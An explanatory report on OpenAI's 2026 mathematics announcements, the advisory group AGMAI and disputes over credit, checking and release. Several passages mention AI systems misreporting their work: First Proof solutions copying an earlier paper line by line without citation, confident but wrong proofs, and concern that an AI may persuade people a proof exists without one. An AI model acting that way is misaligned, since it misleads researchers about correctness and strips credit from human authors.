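# Why OpenAI turned to outside mathematicians in September 2026

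## What did OpenAI announce on 21 September 2026?

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said that an AI model it had not released had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics. An open problem is a precisely stated question with no published answer. On the same day nine mathematicians announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, New Jersey. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release those results.

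Relations between AI companies and mathematicians were already poor. On 8 September, OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, amid a dispute over credit. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argued that the companies damage mathematics by using famous open problems to show off their models. By 21 September, OpenAI had more than a hundred further answers.

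AGMAI advises on how to release results. It does not referee or certify proofs, and it cannot make decisions for OpenAI, so the arrangement is only loosely an external review. OpenAI, not AGMAI, announced the results.

### The announcement

OpenAI's post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, begins with an internal model, meaning one that a company uses itself and has not released. OpenAI started training the model on 28 August and published the Navier–Stokes proof eleven days later. By 21 September, 24 days after training began, the company reported having solved more than 100 further problems "across most areas of mathematics". OpenAI wrote that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and had led to internal discussions about how to inform the field so that it could prepare and adapt. It added that discoveries in mathematics may have a wide range of applications,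 and that it was still working out how to deploy such abilities more broadly.

The post did not include the proofs. A week later, AGMAI wrote in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that OpenAI had "announced the existence of many results without giving details". The Navier–Stokes proof was already public. Most of the other results appeared on 6 October with OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but OpenAI kept the model internal.

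For fifteen days, mathematicians knew that answers existed but could not read them. A doctoral student two years into one of these problems could not find out whether OpenAI already had a proof. Publishing everything at once would also have been difficult, because someone would have to make sense of more than a hundred machine-written papers. OpenAI asked outsiders how to release the results given both problems.

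### Nine mathematicians and their host

AGMAI introduced itself in a guest post on the blog of Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who is not a member. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the group's purpose as advising AI companies on their dealings with mathematical research and mathematicians, "including the responsible presentation and release of mathematical results". The members are:

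| Member | Institutions | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| François Charles | École normale supérieure, Paris | Algebraic geometry |
| Camillo De Lellis | IAS; Gran Sasso Science Institute | Analysis, including fluid equations |
| Timothy Gowers | Collège de France; Cambridge | Combinatorics and analysis |
| Martin Hairer | EPFL, Lausanne; Imperial College London | Probability |
| Nikhil Srivastava | Berkeley; Simons Institute | Theoretical computer science |
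| Ulrike Tillmann | Oxford; Isaac Newton Institute | Topology |
| Ravi Vakil | Stanford | Algebraic geometry |
| Edward Witten | IAS | Mathematical physics |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Harvard | Number theory |

Gowers, Hairer and Witten hold the Fields Medal. The members did not all take the same view of the medallists' declaration. Hairer, in a post the next day, wrote of it in the first person plural, as one of its authors, while Gowers had published an essay on 17 September explaining why he had not signed. Hairer's post contradicts *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that named De Lellis as the only member to have signed. The report's headline also wrongly described OpenAI as creating the group. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board of its own, and they set up an independent group instead, as Wood told The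 Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

OpenAI itself used the word "review" in the one-sentence summary attached to its post, which said it was working with the group "to guide the review and communication of emerging AI results". The detailed terms are narrower than that word suggests. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков*, a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, that OpenAI planned to consult the members on how significant a new result is, how to prepare it for publication and how to present it to other researchers. It also wanted advice on academic standards and on the use of AI tools in research and teaching. A journal's referee also judges significance, but the referee's main job is to check whether the argument holds, and the list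 doesn't include that.

Nine unpaid people could hardly have checked the proofs anyway. There are more than 100, from most areas of mathematics, so checking them would require specialists in each area, and a single hard proof can take a specialist months. AGMAI describes the results, without vouching for them, as ones that OpenAI "report have been produced by their internal model".

AGMAI says on its website that it has no decision-making power at any AI company and that each company is responsible for its own decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Hairer called the role "purely advisory" and wrote that the labs can ignore the advice. According to Сизов, OpenAI wrote that the group would not be responsible for advising it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics.

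The host is a research institute, and neither announcement mentions it having a stake in any AI company's products. National Math Festival's *Institute for Advanced Study (IAS)* describes it as an independent institution, founded in 1930, where permanent faculty and visiting scholars work on basic questions in the sciences and humanities "without pressure for immediate outcomes". Albert Einstein and Kurt Gödel both worked there. Its directory, Institute for Advanced Study (2025), lists four schools, including one for mathematics. De Lellis and Witten both belong to the institute.

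The IAS gives AGMAI mostly office support. Hairer listed help with IT, legal matters and communications, and said that only the nine members take part in their conversations. AGMAI's website links to the projects page of the institute's Jonathan M. Nelson Center for Collaborative Research. The IAS announced that center in 2024 to provide funding, space and expertise for team projects by its scholars and outside researchers (Levin, 2024, *IAS Announces Launch of New Center for Collaborative Research*). AGMAI's members take no payment for their work.

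### How a proof normally becomes accepted

A new proof usually gains acceptance slowly, as people read it. The author posts it online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet examined, and colleagues look for gaps. The author also gives talks at other universities and at conferences, where specialists can ask about the steps they doubt. Meanwhile, the author submits the paper to a journal, whose editor asks other specialists to check it before accepting it. This process, called peer review, often takes many months in mathematics.

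All of this assumes an author who can answer questions. In its September recommendations, AGMAI spelled out the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

Publication is an early stage in the life of an important result. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the medallists' declaration emphasises what happens afterwards. Mathematicians present the result to each other, discuss it and keep simplifying it, until it may fit into a textbook for graduate students or even undergraduates. Some ideas take decades or centuries to become widely used tools. A 200-page proof may eventually be taught in a week of lectures, and by then people know which parts of it mattered.

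Mathematicians sometimes accept a proof that no journal has published. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about three-dimensional shapes, in preprints posted in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Other mathematicians spent about three years filling in the details and writing long expositions, and that work settled the matter. Mathematicians also sometimes accept a proof that no one person fully understands. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the classification of finite simple groups as an example in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). That proof runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any individual can fully absorb.

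Even so, Perelman could answer questions about his preprints, and every part of the classification had a human author who had once understood it. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that with AI-generated mathematics, "usually there's no human who is willing to take responsibility for the output". Someone can still post such a proof as a preprint, but it is much harder to say who should give a talk on it.

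### Open problems, Lean and the two prizes

Open problems range from ones that have defeated leading specialists for a century to ones mentioned at the end of a paper that nobody has yet tried to solve. Mathematicians have many times misjudged a problem's difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, and they often found out only when a surprisingly simple proof turned up. The figure of more than 100 is therefore hard to interpret without the list of problems. It would also help to know how many others the model had tried and failed to solve, but OpenAI published statistics on the model's attempts only with the October release.

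Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or AI model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's notation, and a small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results already established. Mathematicians call rewriting a proof in Lean formalization. A proof that passes is correct for the theorem as stated in the code, but the check doesn't show whose ideas the proof uses or whether anybody understands it. OpenAI published a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof along with the written one, and in October it shared Lean versions of many, but not all, of the other results.

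The Fields Medal gave the declaration its weight. The International Mathematical Union awards it every four years to between two and four mathematicians, none older than 40. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls it the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Newspapers often compare it to the Nobel Prize, which has no mathematics category. Howlett made the same comparison in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, a report on the declaration for Scientific American.

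The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, offered $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026 mathematicians had settled only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Another, the Navier–Stokes problem, concerns whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as roughly 90 years old and presents a proof that the equations can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description fails.

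The Clay institute pays the prize only after a proof has been published, two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it, so the money depends on the slow route described above. There was also an argument about whether OpenAI had solved the intended problem. On the day of the AGMAI announcement, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible, but only through a controversial loophole.

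### Timeline, July 2025 to October 2026

- July 2025: OpenAI reports a gold-medal score by an experimental model on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students whose problems AI systems had failed at "spectacularly" until that year, in the words of Scientific American.
- May 2026: OpenAI shares an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.
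- June 2026: Mathematicians, computer scientists and historians issue the Leiden Declaration, which calls for disclosure of AI use and peer review of all papers, as Scientific American reported.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI publishes ten further results, in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.
- Early August 2026: Leading mathematicians meet at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gives a talk titled "The End of Mathematics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
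- 28 August 2026: OpenAI begins training the internal model.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI publishes the Navier–Stokes proof.
- 11 September 2026: The 25 Fields medallists publish their declaration, and Tao (2026) invites others to sign.
- 18 September 2026: The declaration has over 7,000 signatures, by the count of Proofs and Prompts.
- 21 September 2026: OpenAI announces more than 100 resolved problems, and AGMAI announces its existence.
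- 29 September 2026: AGMAI publishes its recommendations, after more than 600 replies to its call for comments.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases its internal model's results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the number as 372, a count that includes substantial progress as well as full solutions.
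- 22–23 October 2026: Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry meet at Harvard. They recommend that formal proof supplement existing practice, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

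## Which of OpenAI's earlier mathematics announcements were disputed, and over what?

Five of OpenAI's earlier mathematics announcements drew objections, the first in July 2025 and the last in August 2026. At first, critics doubted that OpenAI had earned the score it reported, or that its solutions were new or correct. By the summer of 2026, they mostly accepted the proofs but complained about missing credit and how much OpenAI had left out.

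| Date | What OpenAI announced | Who checked it first | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A gold-medal score on the Olympiad problems | Three former medallists, for OpenAI | No official marking; early announcement |
| October 2025 | Solutions to ten "unsolved" Erdős problems | No outside check reported | The solutions were already in print |
| February 2026 | Six probable solutions to First Proof problems | OpenAI staff, with unnamed experts | An error, and human help |
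| May 2026 | A disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Outside mathematicians whom OpenAI approached | Missing references; unseen failures |
| August 2026 | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | OpenAI staff, and Lean | Missing credit; overstated novelty; uncounted failures |

### The International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025

On 19 July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the details. The model solved five of the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, then agreed on scores totalling 35 out of 42.

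OpenAI had arranged this marking itself. The IMO has its own coordinators and marking guidelines, and Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that OpenAI's graders had not used the guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* Luong worked for a rival, but the guidelines mattered because the score of 35 was the lowest that earned a gold medal, according to Scientific American, and OpenAI would have missed gold if a marker had deducted a single point.

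The more prominent dispute was over timing. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a second-hand report that the IMO had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony, to keep attention on the students. It also quoted a coordinator as saying that the IMO's jury and coordinators generally felt OpenAI had been "rude and inappropriate". Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had not been in touch with the IMO, but that he had spoken to one organiser, who asked only that OpenAI wait until the ceremony was over. Brown said that it had done so. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reported both his reply and a coordinator's claim that OpenAI had posted before the ceremony was over. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* puts the post after the ceremony but before the party.

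Whichever account is right, OpenAI published more than a week before 28 July, while another AI company, Harmonic, still kept to that date. Google DeepMind brought its own announcement forward to the Monday. As Willison recorded, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, pointed out that DeepMind had respected the IMO's original request and that IMO coordinators had officially graded its answers.

OpenAI put its proofs online, so anyone who doubted the score could read them. Users of the Lean community's message board had a link within an hour of the first post in Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025). Luong disputed who had the standing to award a medal, not any particular step in the proofs.

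### The Erdős problems, October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, ranging from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory and other fields. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* counted 1,179 of them on erdosproblems.com. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs that site. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Bloom hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems.

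In a carefully worded post in mid-October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

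Bloom publicly called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved the problems. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on the site meant only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked Bloom before posting, though one message would have settled the matter. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

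Weil deleted the post. Other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged that the model had located existing papers, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Some of the coverage then criticized the model too harshly. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own, but it was OpenAI's staff who presented old solutions as new. By Bloom's account, the model had found references, which is useful when the list's maintainer has missed them.

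### First Proof, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians issued First Proof, a set of ten questions for AI systems. They were frustrated that AI companies announced mathematical results without showing how they reached them, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026). Two of the eleven, Martin Hairer and Nikhil Srivastava, later joined AGMAI.

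As the Erdős posts had shown, AI systems now search the literature so well that an outsider can hardly tell whether a system has solved a problem or found the answer somewhere. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore used ten questions from its authors' own research. The authors had already answered each one in about five pages or less, without putting the answer online or mentioning it in a talk. Most were lemmas, small results on the way to a larger theorem. The authors posted their answers in encrypted form, gave everyone about a week, and asked participants to share complete transcripts of their AI sessions. They took no funding for the project and no work from AI companies while it lasted. In their own preliminary tests, which allowed one attempt per question, the best public models struggled with many of the ten.

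Some of the questions were still contaminated. An archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for the first question, and a proof nearly identical to the proof for the ninth already existed, as Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported. When the organisers ran the questions through AI systems themselves, the systems produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct.

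OpenAI posted ten attempts from an internal model on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six had "a high chance of being correct". Six days later OpenAI lowered the number to five, writing in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its answer to the second problem now looked wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It stood by its answers to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 and described several others as still under review. The figure of five is OpenAI's own estimate, based on feedback from experts it did not name. The organisers never graded the February answers.

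It is also unclear how much of the work on those five was the model's own. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, passed drafts back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The model was still in training during the week, so the answers came from successive versions. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, published in Silicon Reckoner, Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, said the human input was strictly against the project's rules. The organisers had never policed those rules. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the eleven, asked Scientific American how anyone could judge which part was human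 "once there's humans involved".

OpenAI wrote that it hoped to discuss a more rigorous experiment with the organisers, and it then entered one. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran every system themselves and allowed no human input after the start. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models, which ruled out the kind of internal model OpenAI had used in February. About 30 specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and systems from three academic teams took part, and between them the four earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The blind grading was especially important because the project had accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic.

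In the third round in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven out of ten problems right in a single run of at most 24 hours, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The problems were different, so the score can't be compared directly with February's five. But this time OpenAI's staff did not coach the model, and outside referees marked the answers.

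### The unit-distance conjecture, May 2026

In April 2026 Bloom published a list of the ten best Erdős problems. AI systems had already solved several easy Erdős problems, and some people had concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. The list included the unit-distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had settled it.

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by treating the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two grid points lie at distance √m when their difference a + bi satisfies a² + b² = m. Some values of m have several solutions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős chose an m with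 many solutions and then shrank the grid until √m became one unit.

This gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, because log log n keeps growing, though slowly. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, so no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound anyone had proved, in 1984, was of order n^(4/3), well above what Erdős conjectured.

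OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, it found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as n grows. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems called number fields. Erdős had kept one number system and used more and more primes to build m, whereas the model fixed the primes and used number fields of higher and higher degree, which roughly means higher dimension. If the construction in degree d has at most A^d points, and each point has on average at least B^d partners at distance one, where A and B are constants greater than 1, then the average number of partners is at least n^(log B / log A). This is a fixed power of n, which the conjecture had ruled out.

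The hard part is finding an infinite sequence of number fields in which the chosen primes keep splitting into many factors while the root discriminant, a measure of the field's size, stays bounded. The model obtained such a sequence from a theory Golod and Shafarevich developed in the 1960s. The model's argument was more complicated than necessary, and the outside mathematicians simplified it using a 2021 paper by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

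This time OpenAI consulted outside mathematicians before publishing anything. Nine of them wrote a companion paper: Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood. Bloom had criticized OpenAI the previous October, and Gowers and Wood later joined AGMAI. OpenAI had solicited the paper, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* noted.

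The nine did different jobs. In Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Litt recalls that Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because Litt knew the relevant number theory, and recalls being convinced quickly. Gowers heard of the result on a video call, mistook it for a proof of the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. Gowers also admits to lacking the background to assess the proof in detail, and comments instead on what the result implies about AI. Wang thought that the checking had gone smoothly because the argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one.

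Nobody disputed the proof. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Bloom was impressed but a little disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools, whereas this counterexample extended Erdős's own construction. The criticisms in the companion paper were about the use of earlier work. Wood noted that the model's write-up did not properly cite closely related papers. When a human author leaves out such papers, colleagues assume the author did not know them, but a model has in some sense read everything. Wang asked whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI company to derive headline results from their papers, possibly with large sums of money at stake.

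Wood also pointed out that readers learn nothing from one success about the times an AI wrongly claimed a proof. Wood believes it will often be easier for an AI to persuade people that a proof exists than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not well enough prepared for this. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and wrote about the one it solved, though it did publish how often its models succeeded on that problem with varying amounts of computing. It released only an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Even the outside experts saw only an edited version, according to *OpenAI's internal model discovers new math* in the newsletter Natural 20, which cited Scientific American.

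Of the five announcements, OpenAI handled this one best. The checkers were named, they published their reservations together with their praise, and readers got a human explanation on the same day as the proof. But OpenAI had chosen the nine and decided what they could see. Two months later, Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. His comments in May are no less sound for that, since others could check the same short proof, but the move shows how closely the pool of suitable experts overlapped with the people OpenAI wanted to hire.

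### The Leiden Declaration, June 2026

The Leiden Declaration appeared on 2 June, thirteen days after the unit-distance result, but was not a response to it. About 60 researchers had met at Leiden University in the Netherlands in September 2025, and sixteen of them and their colleagues spent the next eight months on the text. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden and one of the sixteen, said that no other text of that length had involved so much debate (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, with a statement from its vice-president, Ulrike Tillmann, who would also join AGMAI. By August more than 3,000 people had signed.

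The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) addressed most of its recommendations to mathematicians. It asked authors to disclose their use of AI and to remain responsible for the correctness of their papers and for complete citations. Because AI tools are known to be bad at crediting ideas, it asked authors to search actively for the sources and to say openly when they could not find them. It also asked that only people receive credit, that mathematical organisations insist on peer-reviewed publication, and that governments regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities.

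The working group also objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts. These announcements are timed to suit the market, often come without a research paper, and tend to emphasize the machine's role over earlier human work. The group asked that companies' collaborations with mathematicians meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and that employees be free to speak openly about company policy.

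The group had no way to enforce the declaration, so a company could ignore it, or quote it approvingly and change little. The group wrote that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but no comparable role in decisions inside companies.

### "Ten advances", August 2026

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. One improved the limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Another proved that non-sofic groups exist; mathematicians had long wondered whether every group was sofic. A group is an algebraic structure that can describe symmetries, and a sofic group is one that finite structures can approximate in a certain sense.

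OpenAI released far more material than before: a 249-page manuscript, the model's narration of how it had reached each solution, and a Lean proof of all ten results. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step still to be proved. OpenAI's staff had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and took responsibility for their correctness. The announcement named no outside mathematicians who had read the proofs beforehand.

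OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. (A token is a fragment of text, the unit by which AI companies charge for their models.) On the day of the release, Willison (2026) took the figure to mean less than $2,000 for each result, and others have repeated that reading. OpenAI's page gives it as a total, which would be about $200 per result. Either sum is very small compared with a mathematician's salary. But the cost of a new theorem also depends on the failed attempts, and Willison noted that there was "no news" on how many problems OpenAI had spent such sums on without finding a solution. Willison also wanted to see the prompts.

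Specialists working through the manuscript raised objections within days. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, found that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper that Miller wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller accused the company of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others." Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that the key step towards the non-sofic group combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper.

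Both findings contradicted OpenAI's original announcement, which had said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. The evidence of intent is weaker. The article's headline attributes the charge of misconduct to experts, but Miller is the only person in the article who makes it. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". If that is right, the company's mathematicians knew about earlier progress that its announcement denied.

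OpenAI changed the wording, and the current version calls each problem simply "a long-standing open problem". A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week.

In a paragraph of the announcement on its responsibilities to mathematicians, OpenAI had written that AI research in mathematics raised questions that "cannot be answered by a technology company alone", and had expressed deep respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration. It also said that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, and that putting a human author's name on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both. This is a reasonable view, though it conflicts with the declaration, which gives credit only to people. OpenAI addressed whether to name a person or a machine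 as the author, but not Miller's question of whose earlier ideas the proof had used.

### Credit, selection and explanation

In February, OpenAI had needed other mathematicians to find the gap in its answer to a First Proof problem. In August, the Lean files made that kind of checking unnecessary, so the experts who read the manuscript could spend their time on where the ideas came from.

Credit was missing from AI-written proofs as well as from OpenAI's publicity. In the second round of First Proof, several AI solutions to one problem borrowed from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. The academic teams had tried to build citation checking into their systems, but it often failed. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. A company that publishes AI proofs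 can therefore expect gaps in the references, and needs somebody who knows the field to fill them before release. OpenAI had such people available in May, but the model's own paper still had gaps, though the companion paper supplied some of the missing history.

The complaint about selection followed from how the models worked. A mathematician picks a few questions and stays with them. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Litt observed that the best results by AI working alone had come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the entries. Readers then see only the solved ones.

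Explanation was the hardest of the three to fix. Wood told The Washington Post in August that the top models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and hurry through the hard parts, and First Proof's referees had noticed the same problem. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, one of the sixteen who wrote the Leiden Declaration, said that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. In May nine mathematicians had explained a single result on the day it appeared, but the ten results in August came from widely separated fields, and explaining them was left to whoever had the expertise and the time. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, whose earlier papers the model had connected, took on the non-sofic group and quickly wrote a paper that simplified and extended the proof. Thom said that the new concepts had emerged only when people engaged with the proof.

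OpenAI had arranged the checking differently each time and decided for itself whom to ask and when. The next dispute over credit came with the Navier–Stokes proof in September.

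## What happened over the Navier–Stokes proof?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid motion under a smooth external force can develop a singularity in finite time. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released three closely related results. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had found them using AI models from both companies. Buckmaster also posted a statement about how OpenAI had learned of their progress and what its staff had then proposed to him.

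Lean had verified the proofs on both sides, so the truth of the theorems was not in dispute. Buckmaster questioned how independently OpenAI had reached its proof and objected to proposals that left Alpöge out. OpenAI denied having seen the two mathematicians' work, but said it could not rule out that data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

### The theorem and its force

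The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every point of a fluid. In symbols,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. A second equation, div u = 0, rules out compression. The first two terms give the acceleration. One of them, (u·∇)u, grows with the square of the speed, so a fast flow can speed itself up further, while the viscous term evens out differences between neighbouring parts of the fluid. The open question was whether viscosity always keeps the motion smooth.

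*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) states OpenAI's theorem precisely. For every positive viscosity, there is a force, smooth in space and time and zero outside a bounded region, under which a fluid starting at rest moves smoothly until time 1 and then breaks down at a single point. The fluid's total kinetic energy stays finite throughout, but its greatest speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

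OpenAI's proof defines the force f as what remains when a chosen velocity is put into the left-hand side of the equation. Anyone can construct a singular flow this way by choosing a velocity that becomes infinite, but f normally becomes infinite too, and an infinite force producing an infinite speed is no surprise. The hard part is finding a motion whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms become infinite near the singular point and still cancel so closely that f is smooth.

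The motion is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. Let s = 1 − t be the time left. According to estimates that Constantin and colleagues extract from OpenAI's manuscript, the vortex's radius shrinks like s^(1/2) and its length like s^(1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100, so it becomes thinner in proportion to its length. The speed is at most of order s^(−1/2 − h). The core's volume is about s^(3/2 − h), so its energy, which scales as volume times speed squared, is at most about s^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite, because the fast-moving region shrinks quickly enough.

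OpenAI's manuscript runs to 166 pages. Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since rewritten the proof for human readers. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they call OpenAI's proof a "major advance" and claim no original mathematics. That paper builds the vortex approximately, which leaves two error terms. One is a remainder that vanishes faster than any power of s and is harmless. The other is a stress in a ring around the core, which need not be small. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) cancels the stress by adding oscillating pulses to the flow.

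The Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no external force always stays smooth, whether in unbounded space (A) or in a repeating box (B). Under statements C and D, which allow a smooth external force, the motion can break down in those same two settings. OpenAI proved C and D. Its theorem therefore leaves open whether an unforced fluid can break down, and some mathematicians regarded the use of a force as a loophole.

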